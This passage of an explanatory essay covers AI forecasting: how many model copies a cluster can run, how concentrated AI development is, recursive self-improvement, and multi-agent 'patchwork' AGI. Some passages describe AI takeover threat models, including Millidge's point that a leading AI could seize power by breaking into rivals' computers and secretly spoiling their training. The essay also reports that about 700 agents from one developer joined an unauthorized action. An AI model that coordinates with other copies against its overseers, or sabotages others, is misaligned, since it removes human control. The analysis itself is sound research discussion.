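copies = (6ND/T) / (2Nv) = 3D/(Tv)

The model's size, N, cancels out because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. With 15 trillion training tokens, 90 days of training and 10 tokens a second per copy, the cluster can run about 580,000 copies, which together generate 5.8 million tokens a second.

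One set of parameters can serve many conversations at once, so the cluster doesn't need 580,000 sets in its memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the rack works most efficiently when it serves about 870 conversations at once.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, the researcher Tom Davidson similarly estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run it on 300,000 tasks at once, at ten tokens a second each. He then assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data as the model before. This gave him millions of parallel tasks for GPT-5 and tens of millions for GPT-6. By the formula, the whole increase comes from the extra data. GPT-5 probably turned out much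 smaller than he assumed, with 50 to 300 billion parameters in use per token, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*.

The number of workers also depends on the choice of ten tokens a second, which sets how much text counts as one worker's output. *Counting AGIs* compares several human speeds, which give the following numbers for the cluster in the example.

| Human speed used as the standard | Tokens per second | Copies |
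|---|---|---|
| Davidson's ten words a second for thinking, speaking and writing | 13.3 | 430,000 |
| Reading | 5.3 | 1.1 million |
| An inner monologue of 100 tokens a minute | 1.7 | 3.5 million |
| Typing | 1.2 | 5 million |

### What breaks the estimate

Chips do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train a model. For each new token, they fetch the parameters and the stored conversation from memory again, so the arithmetic units are often idle. In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumes that generation runs at 5% to 30% of the chips' maximum speed. If training ran at 40% and generation at 10%, the number of copies would fall from 580,000 to 145,000.

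Long contexts reduce the number further. Epoch AI calculated that the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6, could together produce 20 billion output tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. Much of this fortyfold drop occurs because the model has to read 16 times as much text for each answer. Software agents often work with long inputs, so the lower figure is a closer estimate for them.

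Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards, has the opposite effect, because the 6ND rule covers only pretraining. If half of the 90 days went to reinforcement learning, the cluster must have processed its 15 trillion pretraining tokens in 45 days. It would then be twice as fast as the formula implies and could run about 1.2 million copies.

Extended reasoning reduces the work each copy does without changing the number of copies. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens as a person to solve the same problem, 580,000 copies do the work of 5,800 people. *Counting AGIs* considers multipliers from 1 to 10,000, and the right one probably varies widely between tasks. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford finding that coding agents use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code.

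The formula is therefore better at estimating how many streams of text a cluster can produce than how many employees it could replace. It also covers only the training cluster, and a developer may have other chips or rent more.

### Estimates of AI worker populations

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the text OpenAI's models produced in 2025, about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 80 million workers, if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

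A second method uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. On that basis, OpenAI could deploy 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two methods to get a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs.

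Other estimates start from the computing power of a brain. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, for example, Holden Karnofsky supposes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used for training could then run it for 10^16 seconds, or run about 300 million copies for a year. For OpenAI's chips in 2025, a brain-based estimate using 10^15 operations a second per worker gives about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer than the token-based estimate.

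Forecasts for the next few years add assumptions about new chips and better algorithms. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an estimate from October 2026 based on shipments of memory chips.

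| Source | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Planned Obsolescence | GPT-4 on the chips that trained it | 300,000 parallel tasks |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI in 2025 | 7 million workers |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's computing power, end of 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI | Worldwide, on memory shipped through 2027 | 33–171 million agents using the strongest models |
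| Cold Takes | The first human-level AI, around 2036 | About 300 million copies for a year |

The rows count different things, so they don't form a trend, but they suggest that a population of millions doesn't require a very optimistic forecast. How much such a population could achieve is less certain. Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of splitting up their work and recombining the results.

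### How many copies are running now

Companies rarely publish how many agents they have running. Anthropic says that roughly 30,000 ran at once on its most-used internal platform in 2026. Token totals give a rough idea of wider use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, most of it probably text that the models read. Epoch AI estimates that the models wrote about a million tokens per employee per day. One copy writing ten tokens a second, day and night, would produce nearly that much, so Meta had the equivalent of about one such copy per employee.

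Google's models process about 1.2 billion tokens a second. If a ninth of these are output, as Epoch AI assumes, their output equals that of 13 million copies each writing ten tokens a second. Many of these copies would be summarising search results for a few seconds, which is very different from holding a job. Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, so a shortage of chips may soon limit the number of copies.

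### Whether copies are one system or many

Whether copies of a model count as one system depends on the criterion used, such as shared parameters, shared memory, shared goals, common control or the ability to disagree. The answer also depends on how the model is used.

| | Chats with unrelated users | A software team | Negotiators for rival firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
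| Same memory | No | Partly, through shared files | No |
| Same goal | No | Yes | No, their tasks conflict |
| Same controller | The developer, within limits | One customer | Each firm controls its own |
| Able to disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shared parameters are the easiest criterion to check, but they would make all three groups one system. Two opposing armies that used the same open-weight model would also count as using a single AI. Shared parameters matter most for errors. If a model always misreads a certain kind of diagram, a hundred copies will all give the same wrong answer.

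Two copies that start with identical memories begin to differ as soon as they receive different messages. The experience sharing that Genewein and colleagues describe could reduce these differences. A group of copies that merged its experience every minute would look more like one mind than a group that exchanged reports once a week.

Goals are harder to judge because copies with the same training can have conflicting instructions, as the negotiators do. METR reported that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 agents from one developer joined the same unauthorized action. Agents with a common origin can therefore act together without approval, though not all of them necessarily will.

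Copies of a model are under common control if the same party can stop them, change their instructions or replace the model. This test is useful in practice because it identifies who could direct the whole group. But common control doesn't make the copies one mind, just as soldiers under one general are still separate people.

Copies of a model can disagree because they have different information or because the model chooses some of its words at random. This doesn't prove that they are separate, since one person can also reach different conclusions on different days. Disagreement that lasts after the copies share what they know is better evidence that they are separate.

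The software team is the easiest to count as one system, and the negotiators are the hardest. *Counting AGIs* avoids choosing between one system and many by counting how many human professionals the AI's work would replace. It notes that AGI might be less like a set of independent agents than like a central system that appears on many computers as needed and does the work of a whole company. Counting replaced professionals is a sensible way to measure economic output, but not the number of independent decision-makers.

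### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it can solve problems that people could not solve just by having more time.

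A developer can use the same chips to run many copies of a model or fewer, faster ones. The cluster in the example could run 580,000 copies at ten tokens a second or, in principle, 5,800 at 1,000 tokens a second. Planned Obsolescence describes the same tradeoff between 10 million AIs at human speed and 100,000 that think 100 times as fast.

On real chips, running fewer copies speeds up each one by less than a proportional amount. In Epoch AI's idealised formula for one rack, cutting the number of conversations from about 870 to 87 makes each only about 1.4 times as fast. The chips spend most of their time fetching the model's parameters, which takes as long for 87 conversations as for 870. Spreading the model over more chips or using specialised ones can increase the speed, but a developer may have to give up a lot of total output to get very fast copies.

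Quality depends mainly on the model. If nobody in a room can understand a proof, adding a thousand people with the same abilities may not help. But every copy improves as soon as the operator installs a better model. Longer reasoning falls between speed and quality, because the model uses extra tokens to solve problems it would get wrong if it answered immediately.

Speed superintelligence is a property of a single copy, quality superintelligence mostly of the model, and collective superintelligence of a group of copies that work well together. One model can therefore support all three forms. Karnofsky's argument depends only on the collective form. He thinks hundreds of millions of AIs with ordinary human abilities could threaten humanity if they coordinated against it, even if none was smarter than a skilled person.

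### Few models, many copies

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, imagined a future in which one to five companies each have a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. He said that "basically 10 minds" would then decide almost everything. That future would have about ten million workers, and even more bodies if each copy controlled several robots.

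Both sides of the few-or-many debate could be right, because a few powerful models could run as a large population of copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei emphasises the copies. He describes millions of instances of one model, each able to work independently on unrelated tasks.

Kokotajlo's count of ten assumes that training largely fixes an AI's values, so that a million copies have much the same goals. Ten would be far too low if instructions and experience gave copies lasting goals of their own, and could be too high if rival companies' training methods were similar enough to give their models the same goals.

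## What decides whether a few developers or many hold the strongest AI

The number of organisations that hold the strongest AI depends on how much a leading model costs to develop, how quickly competitors can follow, and whether a leader can use its own AI to extend its lead. Counting copies of AI systems doesn't show how many organisations hold the strongest AI, because copies of a single model can do the work of a very large population.

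### Fixed costs and scarce chips

Developing a model costs the same however many people use it. If F is this fixed cost, q the quantity sold and c the cost of producing one more unit, then

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run. A company that sells 10 billion units of a million tokens each has an average cost of $3 per unit. A rival with the same costs that sells a tenth as much has an average cost of $12. The larger company can make a profit charging $4, which wouldn't cover the smaller one's costs. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than several could. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable general-purpose models tends towards natural monopoly.

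The advantage of size shrinks as the market grows, unless F grows too. If both companies sold ten times as much, their average costs would be $2.10 and $3. So far F has kept growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), leading developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

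Most research computing goes into experiments rather than final training runs, which took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A follower who knows which experiments worked could in principle skip many of them and have a smaller F. But in practice, MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training.

A shortage of chips favours companies already ahead. A better model brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to train the next model. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so newcomers can get some of it, but a few large companies hold much of the total. Google controls the most, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Local opposition can also make new capacity harder to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three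 months of 2026.

High fixed costs limit the number of leading developers, but they don't necessarily reduce it to one. The argument from average cost assumes that a company has to cover its costs from sales. AI developers currently fund most of their spending with outside investment, so a company can keep competing for years while losing money. Customers may also prefer different models for different tasks, which would let several companies charge more than it costs to run their models.

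### Decisive strategic advantage

Some writers expect more than a monopoly. Bostrom's 2014 book describes a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let a project dominate the world. That project could suppress its competitors and form a singleton, a single agency that makes the final decisions for the world. The singleton might be an AI or a world government, either democratic or dictatorial.

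Bostrom compared this with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The country may have been able to gain lasting military dominance, but it didn't try to rule the world. Bostrom thought an AI might be less restrained. Human leaders fear failure, have to win over colleagues who disagree, and often care less about gaining more power once they have a lot. An AI with a single goal might have none of these reasons to hold back.

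Whether anyone gains such an advantage depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish a three-day takeoff before anyone else began. That lead would matter little in a twenty-year takeoff, and several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

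### The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would become better at making further improvements. A single project's AI might then go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours, too fast for others to copy it. He argued that modest changes in design can have enormous effects, since human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have built cities and rockets.

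Hanson accepted that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow far faster, but he expected the growth to be shared. Farming and industry each sped up growth, and no single farm or factory town took over the world, because others copied the new methods or traded with those who had them. He thought that intelligence depends on many pieces of knowledge and skill, so one small team was unlikely to produce better versions of all of them than everyone else combined.

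The disagreement is thus about whether progress comes from a few deep insights that one team can keep to itself, or from many small improvements that spread. Developments since 2008 partly support each side. Leading models have required huge amounts of data and computing power, and new methods have spread between companies within months, as Hanson would have expected. But one general method now produces a single model that can translate, program and prove theorems, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than a collection of separately built skills would.

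Yudkowsky's timescale looks less plausible for current systems. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge (2026) notes that this line of thought assumed an AI could think at about the clock speed of a computer chip, billions of steps a second. Today's models produce a few thousand tokens a second at most. Training a successor also tends to take three to six months, however quickly the AI thinks of an improvement.

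### How a time lead becomes a capability lead

The value of a head start depends on how fast the field is moving. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, gives a simple way to calculate it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together, these give about 11, which they round down to 10. If effective compute grows g-fold a year and a follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader's advantage is

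ratio = g^(L/12)

| Lead | 10-fold yearly growth | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 15 | 56 |
| 12 months | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If capability grows at a constant percentage rate, a project with a fixed time lead stays ahead of its rival by the same ratio. The ratio increases if the percentage rate rises and shrinks if it falls. For example, if capability grew with the square of time, the percentage rate would fall. A project in its 16th month would be 1.8 times as capable as one in its 12th, but three years later, with the same four-month lead, it would be only 1.2 times as capable.

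A model with twice the effective compute isn't twice as capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, is a better measure of the difference in capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. This agrees well with Epoch AI's finding that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A four-month lead is therefore worth about 5 points if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about 10 points if it grows a hundredfold. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points more than GPT-5.

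A gap of 5 points would hardly let one company dominate the world. Small differences might matter more in direct conflict, such as an attempt to break into a rival's computers. But growth would probably have to be much faster than it is now for a lead of a few months to become decisive.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Growth could become that fast if AI took over much of the work of developing better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how strong the effect must be to count. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask when progress would be "self-sustaining", meaning that it would keep speeding up even without more human researchers or more computing power for training. Replacing every researcher with AI wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the AI's ability to find them.

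Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. With capability measured in index points, the last term is 6.5, so the middle term must be more than 1/6.5. This means each additional point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

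Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient and the next model gains 0.065 points as a result. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by about 1%, just enough to make algorithms another 1% more efficient. If a point adds more than 15%, each round of this loop brings a bigger gain than the last, but if it adds less, the gains shrink and the acceleration dies out.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a point has recently added about 9%. Anthropic staff reported in spring 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. The true figure may be lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only one input to research.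 But 9% is an average over more than a year, so the most recent points may have added more.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold. If the newer estimate were right and research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7%, below the current 9%. If research effort were growing faster than assumed, the threshold would rise again. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that progress isn't yet self-sustaining.

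AI is doing more of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. These figures measure how much researchers use AI, which may grow faster than its usefulness. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

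The loop could still stall. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost roughly halves, but it can't fall much further until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at some parts of research than others. Experiments need chips, and some abilities may depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. AI could also improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as making programs run faster, while its broader abilities improve at the old pace.

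In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors write that the evidence for these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% probability that effective compute would begin to grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

Even a strong acceleration would favour one developer only if its rivals couldn't share in it. If every company sped up together, the rivals might stay the same number of months behind the leader, but each month would bring more progress, as the table shows. A leader with more chips could also extend its lead by running more AI researchers than its rivals.

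### How often the lead changes

No developer has yet made an early lead last. GPT-4 had the top score on the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

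Some of those changes were a company overtaking its own earlier model, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini. Globaia counts 12 changes from one company to another since GPT-4. The lead has also moved within a small group. Every model at the top since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, ranging from four to 14. The frequent changes are good evidence against a single winner so far, but they don't show that many organisations can reach the front. A ranking of known models also can't show how far ahead a company might be with a model it hasn't released.

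### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so others can run and modify it. The following estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Published | What Epoch AI compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
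| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Computer security skills | 6–7 months |

The rows suggest that the lag is longer for some abilities than for general scores. They don't show that the lag is growing, because they measure different abilities.

The four-month figure may make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are. Epoch AI puts the average gap over the same period at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. By the relation between compute and index points, 8 points correspond to about 3.4 times the effective compute, compared with 2.2 times for a steady four-month lead. A short lag in months can hide a large gap in points if the best closed models improved greatly in those months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb,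 2026) gives an example from another index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and found that the public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the outside companies that host open models for private testing may run them badly, which could explain part of this difference.

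Many tasks don't require the strongest model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. GLM-5.3 also turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Someone who wants to attack an ordinary user may therefore not need the strongest model.

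### How followers keep up

Companies with less computing power can follow the leaders by copying their ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several competitors produced similar models within months, in some cases with much less computing power. Just knowing that something is possible can help competitors a great deal, because they then know where to spend their effort.

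Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs, but they move both to and from the leading developers, so this may help the leaders as much as the followers. Leading American companies pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Followers can also train on the output of a stronger model, which is often called distillation. This takes little data. About 4 billion tokens can pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to a smaller model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. But small models lose a lot of that ability. On a test of competition mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Leaders can limit distillation by keeping their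 strongest models to themselves or selling access only to chosen customers.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for part, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of computing power. The observed lags are consistent with this. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's would be a year behind. If open models are really only four to eight months behind, their developers seem to have made up a factor of about two to five in other ways. This check is rough because it treats a gap in spending as a gap in effective compute. Copying also helps a follower stay close more than it helps them overtake, because it mainly gives them what the leader already has.

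### Falling prices and rival states

Falling prices make older abilities widely available. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. They expect the mental work that today's models can do to become a commodity that customers can buy from interchangeable suppliers. Many companies could then sell last year's abilities, while only a few sell this year's. The strongest models would still matter in contests such as cyber-defence, where being slightly worse than an opponent can be damaging.

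Rivalry between states also makes a single winner less likely, because neither the United States nor China wants to depend on the other for its strongest AI. American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, although Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad and smugglers bring in some chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term, when China may make more of its own chips. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening. But rivalry could also reduce the number of developers within each country, if a government combined its companies' chips and researchers in one national project.

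### Millidge's case for a multipolar outcome

Millidge calls a world under one AI "monotheism" and a world with many AIs of roughly equal power "polytheism". He leans towards the second. He argues that a leader can pull far ahead of its rivals only if its capability doubles in much less time than the length of its lead. A leader four months ahead is twice as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every four months, but more than 100,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. He thinks such short doubling times are unlikely because training a successor takes months, and adding new chips and power stations takes longer.

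The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power before the others caught up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the fastest method, since an AI inside a rival's computers could delete its models or secretly spoil their training. Winning political power would take longer because elections are years apart, and earning enough money to buy up all the chips would probably take longer too. Rivals only a few months behind could defend themselves with AI almost as strong. Whether that would be enough depends on whether attack or defence is easier, which nobody knows for systems much more capable than today's.

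He also considers a leader that keeps growing without making any sudden move. In his view, even a head start of a few months could compound into dominance. But this requires the leader to grow at a faster rate than its followers. If a leader with 110 units of resources and a follower with 100 both grow tenfold, they have 1,100 and 1,000, which is the same ratio as before. Human organisations often become less efficient as they grow, partly because their members pursue their own interests. Copies of an AI might have fewer such conflicts and could share information much faster, so a large AI organisation could keep the advantages of size for longer.

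Millidge answers that weaker powers can join forces, as players of multiplayer strategy games usually do against whoever is winning. For example, a leader with 40 units of strength could defeat any one of three rivals with 20 each, but not all three together. Such alliances make a lasting balance possible even between unequal powers.

The coalition might fail. The rivals would have to recognise the danger in time and trust one another, and the leader could offer one of them a better deal. Two AI systems could also decide to share the world rather than fight over it, as the strongest American and Chinese AIs do in AI 2027. Such an alliance might be hard to distinguish from a singleton, even if it began as a balance of power. A company could also buy its rivals, or the few remaining developers could agree on prices and on who gets access.

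Millidge calls his conclusion speculative. He admits that AI systems might one day learn new skills without retraining, or improve the software around a model in hours instead of months, which would shorten the doubling time. He also doesn't think a multipolar outcome would necessarily be safe. It would give people more chances to correct a badly designed AI, but competition could also favour systems that put their own growth ahead of human interests.

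A multipolar outcome also needn't involve many developers, since five equally strong companies would qualify. Millidge distinguishes such an "oligopoly" from a world with a vast number of independent AIs, and expects the oligopoly if no one gains a decisive advantage.

### Who controls AI in use

A few developers can supply AI to many users who each direct their own copies. One standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of each party's share. If three developers supply 50%, 30% and 20% of all AI work, the sum is 0.38, about the same as for 2.6 equal companies. If a thousand customers each direct an equal part of that work, the sum is 0.001. Both figures describe the same market, so what matters is which decisions developers and customers can each make.

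| Decision | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What a copy works on | The customer, within the developer's rules | Whoever runs it |
| How to change the model | Mostly the developer | Whoever runs it |
| Whether to stop the copies on certain chips | Whoever controls the chips | Whoever controls the chips |
| Whether to stop every copy | The developer | No single party |

With a closed model, customers make most everyday decisions, but the developer can overrule them all at once. With an open-weight model, the developer loses that power as soon as others have downloaded it. If one company made the best open-weight model and a million organisations ran it, development would be very concentrated, but there would be very little central control. Those organisations would still need chips, so the owners of large data centres would have some power over them.

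The data on developers are fairly clear. A handful of American companies take turns in the lead, and open-weight models follow some months later. The data on use are much less complete. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, which suggests that many customers still pay for closed models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers, several of the most popular models are Chinese. Epoch AI warns that this can mislead, because most Claude users probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Organisations that run open-weight models on their own chips don't have to report it, so any count based on revenue or on such services will miss some of the least centralised use.

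## Whether many limited agents can add up to general intelligence

Developers compete mainly to build the strongest single model. General intelligence might instead come from a group of limited agents working together, just as a company can build an aeroplane that none of its employees could build alone. Experiments with today's agents give this idea mixed support, since teams do far better than a single agent on some tasks and far worse on others.

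### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from what AI systems do, which is provide services such as translation or image recognition. He expected these services to multiply until together they covered almost every task, and called the result "comprehensive AI services". Most writing about superintelligence at the time pictured a single mind-like agent.

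One service would develop new services. If a customer needed something that no existing system could do, this service would interpret the request, suggest a design, build and test a new system, and improve it after feedback. Because missing abilities could be added this way, the services together could do what a general intelligence does, even if each one were limited. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence". AI research also consists of tasks, so services could gradually take it over and speed it up without any one system redesigning itself.

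Drexler pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of the space like a tile, and a gap between tiles represents tasks that no service covers yet. A computer could use the same idea to direct requests, by describing each task and service as a list of numbers and choosing the service whose numbers best match the task's.

He argued mainly that specialisation is efficient. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little knowledge in common, so different people can learn them at the same time, and merging the jobs would bring little benefit. He also described a translation program in which one component passed pieces of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks came to specialise in different aspects of language during training, although nobody had assigned them specialities.

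That example also counts against Drexler, because all the specialists were parts of one program. He found it hard to imagine what it could even mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Language models have since come much closer to this than he seems to have expected. His account of how people would use AI has been more accurate, since companies sell access to models as a service and use them to develop more software.

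Drexler's proposal also separates general ability from general goals. A translation service might need deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but its job would end once it had translated the text. A collection of such services could surpass people at nearly everything without any of them having goals beyond its own task.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), proposes the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which is that a network of agents might reach AGI before any single agent does. The paper defines AGI as a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform.

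The paper's example is a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends, and agent A combines the results.

A patchwork AGI would handle most kinds of work by sending each task to whichever agent had the best skills or tools. Nobody would need to design the whole network. Shared protocols already let agents find one another and exchange requests, and agents could buy skills they lack. General ability might build up gradually, or appear suddenly when somebody introduced a better program for dividing up work. People could fill gaps, for instance by handling physical tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if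 the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

One reason to expect such networks is cost. Suppose, with invented prices, that the strongest model costs $1 per task, while a specialised model costs $0.05 but can handle only 90 of every 100 tasks. Using the strongest model for all 100 tasks costs $100. Using it for only the ten hard tasks, and the specialised model for the rest, costs $14.50, plus perhaps $2 for a program that sorts the tasks. The saving depends on accurate sorting. If the program sent five hard tasks to the specialised model by mistake, and each failure did $20 of damage, using the strongest model for everything would have been cheaper.

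Another reason is that knowledge is dispersed. A hospital's agent has records of which patients need a drug, and a supplier's agent has records of how much is in stock. Each may be barred from sharing all its records, but they can still agree on a price and a delivery date. This argument applies even if both agents are copies of the same model, because they have different information.

### One model in every role

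The usual reply is that one general model can do every agent's job. The agents in the financial example differ mainly in their tools, so a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could write the report.

The reply has become stronger since the paper appeared. Tomašev and colleagues noted in December 2025 that most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By spring 2026, the best model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 16 hours. As single models improve, fewer tasks require a team, and one model might reach the paper's standard before any network of weaker models does. Copies of one model would also share its gaps, unless one copy had a tool that made up for them.

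Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a mathematical argument for specialists. Ignoring constants, they estimate the error after training on N examples as

one model: N^(−1/D)

K specialists: K · N^(−1/d)

D is the number of dimensions needed to describe all the tasks together, and d is the number needed for the most complex single task. If D = 12, d = 4 and K = 10, the single model and the specialists both have an error of about 0.32 after a million examples. After a trillion, the single model's error is 0.1 and the specialists' is 0.01.

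The calculation assumes that somebody has already divided the tasks perfectly and that a router almost never sends a task to the wrong specialist. It includes no such help for the single model. Yet a large model can learn to process different inputs with different parts of its network, and what it learns from one task may help with another. Liao and colleagues therefore give a good reason to divide knowledge into parts, but those parts could all belong to one model.

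### The social view of intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and argue that intelligence has always been social. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and law let institutions outlive their members. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries, for example, didn't need to understand the economy his records helped to run.

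Evans and colleagues expect AI to follow the same path, with billions of people and even more agents working in changing combinations. An agent with a hard problem could create copies of itself, give them different parts of the work and merge the results. The system's success would depend partly on its institutions. A court works because the judge, lawyers and jury have well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues think large groups of agents will need similar arrangements.

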